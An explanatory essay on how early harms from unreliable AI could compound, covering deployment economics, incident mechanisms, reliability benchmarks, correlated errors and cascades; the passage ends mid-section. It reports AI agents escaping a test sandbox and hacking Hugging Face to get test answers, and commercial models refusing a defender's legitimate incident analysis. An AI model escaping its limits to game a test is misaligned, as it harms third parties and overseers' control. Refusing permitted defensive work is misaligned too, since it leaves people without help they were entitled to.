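# Harms from imperfect AI before advanced AI: how early failures could build on one another

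## What the scenarios claim and the terms they use

The best-known accounts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) begin with a machine far more intelligent than any person. A smaller group of scenarios begins earlier, with useful but unreliable systems that people use anyway. These systems cause harm, or give some groups a lasting advantage over others, leaving society less able to cope when more capable AI arrives.

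An invented example shows how early failures might build on one another. Several electricity companies buy the same AI system to forecast demand and plan repairs. It makes more mistakes than the engineers it replaces, but it costs a fraction of their salaries, so the companies lay off most of them. One winter the system makes bad forecasts during a kind of cold spell that was rare in its data. Because every company relies on the same forecasts, they all run short of power on the same night. The grid fails, and so do hospitals and water pumps. Repairs take weeks because few people remember how to plan them, and many customers stop trusting the companies and the government. A few years later, a much more capable system comes on the market. The government lacks the staff to test it properly and the public trust to set limits on it, and gives it control of the grid.

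### Terms

Imperfect AI is a system capable enough to be worth using but wrong, or badly behaved, often enough to cause harm. A weak system would do little damage, since nobody would use it to run something like a power grid. In late 2026 the strongest models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, yet they still fail in ways that person would not. *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer, describes such models as "jagged", meaning that they exceed human ability in some areas and lag far behind it in others.

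Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence refers to the most capable systems in this range. As Transformer notes, there is little agreement on what would qualify, so the period "before advanced AI" has no clear end.

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little or no human approval of each step. The forecasting system in the example only gives advice. If it switched the power lines itself, it would be an agent, and its mistakes would take effect before anyone could check them.

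Misalignment is a system's pursuit of something other than what its developers or users intend. For example, a system that earns a high score for quick repairs might log repairs as complete before the crews have finished. A forecast that goes wrong for lack of data on cold weather is an error but not misalignment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misalignment from misuse, in which people set out to do harm with AI, and from systemic risk, which arises from how AI fits into institutions and which no single actor intends. It adds that most real cases mix these causes. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) instead counts harm from a system that competently pursues a bad goal as an accident, together with ordinary malfunctions.

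Bales's list also shows that "harms from imperfect AI" is a slightly misleading label. He names seven ways AI could do harm: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, falling wages or employment, and the concentration of wealth and power. Only accidents depend on the AI going wrong, and several of the others would get worse if the AI worked better.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Michael Aird, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He compares Bostrom's definitions with the philosopher Toby Ord's shorter one, which is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, includes cases without extinction, such as a nuclear war that leaves the survivors at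 subsistence level for good, or a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, would add a future in which people survive but their lives are, on average, unacceptably bad.

"Catastrophic" on its own is a much looser term. Grey and Segerie use it for harm that affects about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, and from which humanity can recover. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of experts, the threshold is more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The two thresholds use different measures, so they are hard to compare directly, but both are far below an existential catastrophe.

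### Where the scenarios come from

Older writing on existential risk from AI focused on a single event. Alan Turing warned in 1950 that machines might eventually take control, and Bostrom in 2002 described a first superintelligence that annihilates humankind because its makers gave it the wrong goals. In a 2020 passage that Kasirzadeh quotes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Ord takes catastrophe to mean "a single decisive event", as opposed to a combination of events that is bad in total.

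Kasirzadeh reads Ord's wording as a commitment to sudden, overwhelming disasters, which is probably too strong. As Aird points out, Ord also discusses climate change as a possible existential catastrophe. He dates such a catastrophe to the point of no return, which could pass long before the worst effects, so the decisive moment need not be dramatic. Ord's wording does exclude a long decline with no decisive moment, but Kasirzadeh's alternative has one, since smaller harms build up until some trigger causes collapse. The remaining disagreement is about whether to look for the danger in the final event or in the years that made it fatal.

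Meanwhile, separate research studied harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, leaks of private data and the spread of false information. Writers usually distinguished these from existential risk by scale, and treated the social harms as limited and recoverable. In a 2023 CNN interview, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Google to speak about existential risk, said his worries were different from those of the prominent AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not think were "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh suggests two reasons for the split. Work on existential risk developed around the idea of AI as a goal-seeking agent, while work on social harm covered many other kinds of system. Several leading figures in existential risk also held philosophical views, such as longtermism (roughly, that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions),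 that people working on social harm found objectionable or irrelevant.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had tried to map some of the ground between them before Kasirzadeh or Bales wrote. In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI* he listed five concerns and set aside the most familiar, that power might pass to misaligned agents with general abilities. Four remained:

- Human elites might use AI to concentrate power to an unprecedented degree.
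- Competition might push organisations towards AI that chases easily measured targets, until the damage amounts to a "slow-rolling catastrophe".
- AI might make catastrophic conflicts easier to start or more likely.
- AI systems might themselves matter morally, and people might treat them badly.

Ngo took the slow-rolling catastrophe from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but cut it from one version of the post after Christiano replied that he "didn't mean to make any distinction of this kind". Christiano's scenario did not depend on whether the systems were narrow or lacked agency. It rested on the observation that easily measured goals are easier to pursue, so whoever pursues them tends to win. A lack of agency does not distinguish scenarios that start with imperfect AI more generally, since many of them include AI agents.

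Ngo was also sceptical of much of what he discussed. He considered a case close to the blackout above, in which society comes to depend on a single AI system to run a service such as the grid. He expected normal mechanisms to deal with it, especially since so many people already distrust AI.

### Three claims about order and cause

Discussions of early harms often mix three claims: that some harms come before others, that the earlier harms contribute to the later ones, and that the earlier harms are enough to cause the later ones. Each claim needs its own evidence.

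The scenarios claim that imperfect AI will cause harm before advanced AI arrives. This is already true of small harms. Grey and Segerie cite the AI Incident Database, a public record of over 1,000 cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Transformer forecasts that if progress stays uneven, the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. MIT's experts, on average, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks, assuming governments and companies add no new safeguards. These figures are judgments, and they should not be added together because a single disaster could fall under several of the 18 risks. They also don't show whether advanced AI will arrive before 2030.

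*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends near-term work on AI harms partly because it builds knowledge of how to manage them before greater risks appear. This reasoning requires that today's harms come first and that the lessons carry over, but not that today's harms affect later ones.

The claim about contribution is that early harms make later ones more likely or more severe. Bales applies it to takeover, in which AI agents seize control of society. He argues that in a society AI has already damaged, an AI would need less ability and less desire for power to attempt a takeover, and he offers this as a reply to anyone who doubts that AI will have enough of either. Powerful people may by then have given AI systems a great deal of authority, so a takeover would require less skill and be less likely to fail. Institutions in disarray would also be slower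 to recognise the attempt and to agree on how to stop it. Bales presents this as support for existing arguments about takeover, not as an independent argument.

Early harms could precede later ones without contributing to them, because both could have a common cause. For example, competition may drive companies to release unsafe systems now and again in ten years, without the early release influencing the later one. An early harm contributes to a later one only if the later one would have been less likely, or milder, without it. Early harms can also make later ones less likely. Bales grants that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, which would prevent other harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists ways AI can strengthen a society's defences, such as detecting cyberattacks and converting old, vulnerable code into safer forms. Bales deliberately leaves out such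 benefits because he wants to understand the worst cases. His argument gives a believable mechanism but little guidance on how often it would outweigh the effects that reduce harm.

The claim about sufficiency is that early harms could be catastrophic even if advanced AI never followed. In one version, a single event could be enough. Transformer gives the example of an ill-intentioned expert who develops a new biological weapon using a model that is good at biology but has no general intelligence. The article treats this as a disaster but doesn't argue that humanity could never recover. In another version, Kasirzadeh argues that the combined damage from AI applications might threaten humanity's existence, even though no single application does. Her scenario therefore depends on contribution among the early harms and sufficiency for their total. It doesn't depend on order, because superintelligence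 never has to arrive.

Contribution and sufficiency are harder to separate than they look, as an example from Greaves shows. Someone helps another person across a road, which leads, through a chain of effects nobody could foresee, to a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later. If an existential catastrophe is any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value, then helping the person across the road was one. Greaves finds this a little strange, though perhaps harmless, and goes on to consider definitions based on how much value one should expect to lose, given what one knows at the time. Whether the blackout counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on which kind of definition is used. If the definition is based on results, nobody could be sure on the night. If it is based on expectations, the blackout would count at once if it drastically cut humanity's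 prospects, even if good luck later restored them. So one writer may say that early harms cause the catastrophe and another that they are the catastrophe, and both may have the same events in mind. Bales covers both cases with the phrase "cause or constitute".

### The sequence

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) breaks the route to a single harm into stages: someone develops an AI system, someone uses it in a way that could do damage, and an initial harmful event follows. Scenarios about imperfect AI need a longer chain, because they concern the effect of one harm on the next. It has six steps:

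1. Deployment: organisations put a system to work although it makes mistakes, often because it is cheaper than the people it replaces.
2. Spread: its errors reach other people and other systems. When a failure in one system causes failures in others connected to it, the result is a cascade.
3. Unequal gains: some people, firms or states get far more from AI than others do, and they turn the gain into a lasting advantage.
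4. Accumulation: separate harms wear down resilience, which is a society's capacity to absorb damage, notice errors and repair them.
5. Influence on successors: developers use flawed AI to help build and check the next generation of systems, and some of the flaws pass down.
6. Response: people notice what is going wrong and correct it, or they fail to.

The steps need not follow a strict order. Unequal gains can arise without any error. Bales observes that a handful of countries, chiefly the United States and China, develop most of the advanced models, and even flawless systems could widen the gap between states. Few authors' arguments require every step. Kasirzadeh's route to collapse involves deployment, spread and accumulation but does not require successors. Bales's route to takeover ends with highly capable agents, but his argument does not depend on whether flawed AI helped to build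 them.

A response at any point can end the sequence early. If the electricity companies had rehired their engineers after a first small outage, the example would have ended there. Ngo was doubtful about a slow-rolling catastrophe largely because he expected that harm on an unprecedented scale would bring unprecedented support for stopping whatever caused it.

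## Why unreliable AI is put to use and how its errors do damage

The electricity companies in the hypothetical blackout replaced engineers with a system that made more mistakes. They could have done this without being careless or badly informed. A company pays all of its employees' wages but usually only part of the cost of its errors, so replacing employees with an unreliable system can be profitable.

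### When unreliable AI pays

Suppose a firm can handle each case, such as an insurance claim, with either a person or an AI system. Ignoring other costs, the AI is the more profitable choice when:

saving per case > extra error rate × loss per error × share of the loss the firm bears

The extra error rate is how much more often the AI errs than the person it replaces. Suppose an AI saves a firm $4 a case, its extra error rate is 2 percentage points, and each mistake costs somebody $1,000. The extra mistakes cost $20 a case on average. If the firm bears 10% of that through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers, it pays $2 and comes out $2 ahead per case. Other people bear the remaining $18, so society as a whole loses $16 a case.

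The firm's decision depends heavily on what share of the damage it pays for. At 20%, it would break even. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would use the AI only once the extra error rate fell below 0.4%, and at that point society would gain too.

A better model does not necessarily reduce total harm. If the firm saves $4 a case by using AI and bears 10% of the damage from errors, it will accept any task on which the AI's extra errors cost less than $40 a case in total. At an extra error rate of 2%, it will use the AI only where a mistake costs less than $2,000. If a new model cuts that rate to 0.5%, the limit rises to $8,000. The old tasks become safer, but the firm now has a reason to use the AI for more consequential work, where the expected damage can again approach $40 a case. Whether total harm rises or falls depends on how much of that work there is.

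All this assumes that the firm knows the error rate, and it may not. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a case that suggests why. Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care that disabled people received under a public health programme. Many people's hours fell drastically although their health had not changed. The software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and it miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of the people in the programme. Despite continuing complaints, neither the state agency nor the software's vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code. The people harmed could not inspect it themselves, and the agency and vendor had little to lose by leaving it alone. A firm that bears little of the loss can therefore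 tolerate the errors it knows about and has much less reason to look for others.

Letting an AI's decisions take effect before a human checks them can also go fairly well. *Explain Your Code* (2026) studied an AI examiner that questioned 247 students about their programming work in 546 sittings. The model cost at most $1.37 a sitting on average. Human examiners would have needed about 146 hours for the sittings alone, while a teaching assistant spent about 40 hours running the system over the semester. The system recorded grades without human review, but students could appeal to the teaching assistants. They filed 23 appeals over 461 graded results. Thirteen concerned one recurring error, which the staff corrected for every affected student. The appeals give only a minimum for the number of mistakes, since few students complain about a grade that is too high. Still, the possible loss was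 small, and students could get it reversed quickly.

Bales points out that accidents happen without AI too, so AI makes matters worse only if it causes more accidental harm than whatever it replaces. He describes two ways this could happen. An AI system might make more errors than people but cost so little that organisations use it anyway, as in the insurance example. Or it might make fewer errors but cause larger accidents, for instance because it runs a system so interconnected that one fault makes the whole system fail.

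An AI system can be more reliable than the people it replaces and still cause larger accidents, because its failures happen together. If 1,000 clerks each have a bad day once in 100 days, independently of one another, ten fail on an average day and more than 25 hardly ever do. An AI system that takes over all their work and has a bad day once in 200 days halves the average to five failures a day, but its failures come 1,000 at a time. If customers or hospitals can cope with 25 failures in a day but not with 1,000, the more reliable system does more damage. A firm that compares only average error rates will miss this. The examiner's recurring fault was a very small example of the same problem, because a mistake in one system reached every student whose work triggered it.

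### Competition

Competition may force a firm to replace staff it would rather keep. If a rival insurer adopts the AI and uses half of its $4 saving to lower prices, customers can see the lower prices but can't easily compare error rates. The insurer that kept its staff then loses business even if it makes fewer errors.

The best-known formal model of this kind of pressure is *Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which several teams of AI developers race to build the first transformative system. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the "enmity"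 if a rival wins safely. Enmity measures how much the team minds losing.

When two teams know each other's skill, the weaker team can overtake only by cutting its safety below the leader's by more than the skill gap. It will do so if it prefers winning at that greater risk to letting the leader win. The leader therefore lowers its own safety until overtaking is no longer worthwhile for the weaker team. At that point, the leader's safety equals the skill gap divided by the enmity (or 1, if that is lower), where an enmity of 1 means each team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. With a skill gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. At an enmity of 0.4 the chance is 50%, and at 0.2 or below the leader takes every precaution.

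Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

In the race model, unlike the insurance example, the winning team in a sense bears the full loss from a disaster, because it loses everything, yet it still cuts safety. Making firms pay for the harm they cause would therefore weaken the pressure to cut safety without removing it. The model has a single prize and a single chance to fail, whereas an insurer makes thousands of small mistakes in a market with many sellers, and its customers may eventually notice. The model better fits the few companies that build the most capable AI models, if they believe that being first will give them a lasting lead.

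### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann's report is the most systematic attempt to classify the harms that have followed AI deployment. It identifies six mechanisms of harm, drawing on the AI Incident Database, the public record of harms and near misses that Grey and Segerie cite.

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build a system to do harm | Apps that produce fake nude images of real people |
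| Misuse | Users turn a system to harmful ends that its developer did not intend | State-backed hackers using ChatGPT for phishing |
| Attacks on AI systems | Attackers corrupt a system, disable it or extract its data | Prompts that make a chatbot ignore its safeguards |
| AI failure | A system errs, breaks down or gives biased results | The Arkansas care algorithm |
| Failure of human oversight | Supervisors do not notice or overrule a system's mistakes | Britain's cancellation of visas after a faulty voice check |
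| Integration harm | A system works as intended but does not suit its setting | Starbucks software that gave staff erratic shifts |

CSET researchers had earlier studied more than 200 incidents, tracing the "chain of harm" in each from the system's deployment to the damage. Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from recurring patterns in those chains. Those incidents were not a random sample, so she then tested the six categories on 200 incidents drawn at random from the database, which had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023. AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, playing a part in 89 of the 200. In 48 cases, outsiders could not tell harm by design from misuse because they did not know which model was involved or what its makers had intended.

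The figure of 89 is good evidence that organisations use AI for work it can't yet do reliably, which is how Hoffmann reads it. It doesn't show how often AI fails, because the database doesn't count the uses that went well.

Human oversight should reduce errors by catching mistakes before they do damage, but it can fail, as a British visa case shows. The testing organisation ETS ran English tests for people who had to prove their competence to stay in Britain, and it used voice recognition software to detect candidates who had sent someone else to take the test. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before a result became invalid, and they invalidated more than half of the flagged tests and marked the rest as questionable. The British government cancelled visas and began deportations based on those results. Hoffmann attributes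 the failure partly to automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective than it is. Looking at the totals would have raised doubts about the software, but the staff judged one recording at a time.

People who supervise AI may also have good reasons to defer to it. NarxCare, an American tool, gives doctors a score for each patient's risk of opioid misuse. Its maker says the score should only inform decisions. But many states require doctors to consult the system before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some of them the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences follow the score, and some patients in pain go without medication. Drivers using driver-assistance systems can have too little time to step in. American safety investigators found many crashes in which the car had handed control back to the driver less than a second before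 impact.

Integration harm doesn't fit the deployment condition. Chicago's police introduced a system that detects gunshots by sound. It sent officers out about 70 times a day and doubled such dispatches. Officers then responded more slowly to emergency calls and were less likely to make an arrest. Even if its extra error rate is zero, a system like this can take resources from people who never deal with it, and nobody will record their loss as an AI error.

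Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is. Many of her cases involve simple software built for one purpose, so a system doesn't need to be highly capable to cause harm. But establishing the weak correlation would require data on how widely people use each system and how much damage each does, which the report doesn't have. Older, simpler systems have also had more time to accumulate incidents.

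By October 2025 the database held more than 1,200 incidents, 279 of them added that year. It relies on journalism, so it over-represents striking events and subjects already in the news. The growth could reflect more harm, more use of AI, more reporting, or all three. One entry may cover a single injury or many similar cases, and the database leaves out harms that don't occur as separate events, such as damage to education from relying too much on AI. Hoffmann suspects it understates integration harm in particular.

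### How reliable current systems are

A firm deciding whether to use AI needs to know how often it will fail, but most published tests measure whether a model can solve a problem at all. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures both. The test, which Google published in November, has 544 prompts that most people would find easy, in groups of four close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

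The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and all five reached 100% with repeated tries. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants of the same question, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top consistent score. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models longer to reason helped far less on visual questions than on text.

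The exam tests known weak spots. For each group of questions, the researchers started from one that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong within four tries, and they kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd. A score of 85.8% therefore does not mean that a leading model fails one easy task in seven in ordinary use. The exam's more useful result is the gap between getting something right once and getting it right every time, because a firm that automates a task needs it done right every time.

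Small failure rates also add up over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only about 54% of the time, if the errors are independent and nothing corrects them. Agents often correct their own errors, so the real figure can be higher, but only if they notice them.

AI models are less consistent on harder work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), seven models each attempted expert-written software engineering tasks five times. Of the 699 model-task pairs, 26 earned full credit on every run and 14 earned nothing on every run. The other 659, about 94%, had partial solutions or results that changed from run to run. A buyer also could not count on the model with the best overall score to do best on every task. The two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, and each was ahead on several of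 them.

*Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) separates ability from reliability by comparing each model's best run out of three with its average. On the high-energy physics tasks, six of eight models had best runs that averaged within a narrow range, 0.63 to 0.71 out of 1. Their average scores differed more, largely because some failed more often, not because they lacked the ability. A buyer who saw only a demonstration of each model at its best would miss this difference.

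One possible remedy is to have the model estimate its chance of being right in each case and pass the doubtful cases to a person. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested something similar with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, which chose 100 mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least an even chance of resolving. Its estimates were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as probabilities. A firm could use such a ranking to send the least certain cases to staff, but it could not work out from the estimates how many errors remained in the rest. The evidence is limited because the study covered one model, had to drop 13 of the conjectures, and included some problems with similar proofs. Its results on open conjectures also may not apply to work such as processing insurance claims.

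### Scattered errors and consistent ones

The damage that errors do depends on their pattern as well as their number. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems tend to fail consistently, as if pursuing the wrong goal, or erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one try to the next. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when all errors are consistent, to 1, when all are inconsistent.

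A simplified example with electricity forecasts shows how the measure works. Suppose true demand is 100 units. If a system forecasts 110 three times, its squared bias is 100, its variance is 0, and its incoherence is 0. If it forecasts 90, 100 and 110, it is right on average, so all of its error is variance and its incoherence is 1. If it forecasts 100, 110 and 120, its squared bias is 100 and its variance is about 67, so its incoherence is 0.4.

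Hägele and colleagues sampled at least 30 answers per question in most of their experiments, which covered science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. Because harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more incoherent, although about as accurate.

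Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a known optimum. Bias fell faster than variance as these models grew, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

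Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable behaviour, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This would fit scenarios that begin with imperfect AI better than those about a determined superintelligence. But the models they tested date from 2025, and incoherence is only the unpredictable share of total error, so it can rise while both unpredictable and consistent errors become rarer. The tasks also had clear correct answers, and the researchers believed that the models' training goals matched the tasks well. They warn that if developers train a model towards a badly specified goal, consistent errors could make up most of the total as models improve.

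The two kinds of error call for different checks. A firm can catch many scattered errors by running the system several times and comparing the results. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias did not change. Comparing runs misses a consistent error because every run makes the same mistake. Averaging also helps little once an agent has acted, since a second attempt does not undo a payment or restore a deleted file.

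### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 looked more like the consistent pursuit of a badly specified goal. AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. According to a statement by OpenAI (2026), the company was measuring how well its models could hack and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got online, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

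The intrusion did limited damage. Hugging Face reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached a small set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. It found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists, and it reported the matter to law enforcement. In a later technical report, OpenAI said the intrusion had reached 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing machines and four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data, but its models had also used four accounts on four other services.

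Several days passed before anyone knew the cause. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to Avcioglu, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and told Hugging Face the next day.

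The agents' behaviour combined both of the patterns that Hägele and colleagues distinguish. Most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, as Forlini reports, but the agents kept working towards one objective for days. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the investigation concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Any destructive commands it sent to the company's cloud systems were in a mode that only simulates the result. The objective was too narrow because success meant obtaining the answers, regardless of the harm to another company. This is the kind of consistent error that the 2026 paper warned about, and running the test again would not necessarily have exposed it.

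AI failure and failure of oversight fit the incident best among Hoffmann's six mechanisms, since nobody set out to attack Hugging Face. The deployment condition also applies loosely, because OpenAI got a more realistic measure of its models' abilities by testing them with fewer safeguards, and another company bore much of the harm when the test went wrong. Unlike in a typical deployment, though, the model that did most of the work was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The sequence of harms can therefore start with a developer's own tests, and rules that apply only to publicly released products would not cover them.

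Hugging Face also ran into a different kind of AI error during its response. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's. They refused much of the work because the material looked like an attack and their safeguards could not tell a defender from an intruder. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines. The company said this is not an argument against safeguards. Still, a fair estimate of a system's error rate has to include the legitimate requests it refuses, and these refusals can matter most in an emergency.

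*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, relates the intrusion to the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued in 1984, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that complex technological systems will have accidents however well people manage them. He saw this as a reason to consider redesigning or abandoning some technologies. The essay replies that a society may reasonably decide that accepting the accidents is better than redesigning the technology, particularly when they reveal weaknesses it can then repair.

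This applies the deployment condition to a whole society, and again raises the question of who bears the loss. A society can benefit on average while most of the damage falls on people who had no say, as it did with the Arkansas patients and the British visa holders. The July incident is also only weak evidence that such accidents are inevitable. OpenAI's remedies include stricter network limits, more isolated test environments and closer monitoring, all of which it could have put in place beforehand.

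## How one failure spreads to many systems

In the hypothetical blackout, the electricity companies all ran short on the same night because they relied on the same faulty forecasts. The hospitals and water pumps then failed because they were tightly coupled to the grid, depending on it with little to fall back on. Speed makes both shared faults and tight coupling worse, because it leaves people less time to step in.

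### Shared faults

As the earlier example of 1,000 clerks showed, failures with a shared cause happen at the same time, even when the average number is no higher. A shared model can also look safer than it is. Suppose 1,000 offices use the same AI model, and on 1 day in 100 it fails in all of them. A three-month trial has about a 40% chance of ending without a single failure. If the offices failed independently at the same rate, the trial would produce around 900 failures.

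Most real cases lie in between. Correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly failures tend to coincide, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). For N offices that each fail with probability p, the standard deviation, which is roughly how far the daily number of failures strays from its average, is:

√(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

For the 1,000 offices, this is about 3 when ρ is 0, 32 when ρ is 0.1, and about 100 when ρ is 1, so even a weak tendency to fail together is enough to produce days when many offices fail.

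Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with planting a single crop that one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking available to both. If both use the shared ranking, the firm that chooses second gets the next name on the same list. Its own ranking would have been an independent second opinion, which might have caught a mistake in the shared one.

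Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own judgment and that each firm does better by using, even though the two hires would be better overall if neither firm used it. This isn't true of every accurate algorithm, since a perfect ranking would give the firms the two best candidates.

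Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on how much a similar hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But a small overall loss can fall heavily on a few people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of that 20% were probably unsuitable, so not all of the agreement between models was error.

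The same study found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The comparison with random choice may exaggerate the problem, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and unrelated models could pick the same one. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on assumptions about how independent models would behave, and on which models and questions are compared.

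Models can make the same mistakes because they were trained on the same data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish errors that come from gaps in the training data from errors that come from chance during training. Retraining on the same data can help with chance errors, because different runs may go wrong in different places, but it cannot fill a gap in the data. Suppose a certain kind of cold spell makes up one in 1,000 weather records. A training set of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and every model trained on that set would share the gap. With 5,000 records, the chance falls below 1%.

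Later stages of training can add to the similarity. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, studied preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the kinds of answers that people prefer. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation between errors from 0.56 to 0.80. They also had ten copies of a small model bet against one another on the answers to questions, and converted the correlation between their errors into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

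effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

At a correlation of 0.70, ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and even 40 copies no more than about 1.5. The market was no more accurate than one copy answering alone. The models were much weaker than today's best, and the questions were about common misconceptions, which may have made their errors more alike than usual.

Agreement among AI systems helps when the information they share is right. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, put AI traders into a simulated stock market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the stock's true value. The researchers then showed every AI trader commentary claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. With this commentary, the price strayed further from the true value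 as AI traders were added, and in an all-AI market the average error reached five to seven times the baseline. The commentary told the AI traders to use the lower figure, so the test partly measured how readily they followed bad instructions. In a separate test of seven models, the more capable ones behaved more alike in ways that the gap between price and value did not explain, and having the same developer made no significant difference to how alike they were.

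### Cascades

A shared fault can hit systems that have no connection with one another, whereas a cascade travels along the connections between them. If each failure causes R others on average, the first causes R more, those cause R², and so on. As long as R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

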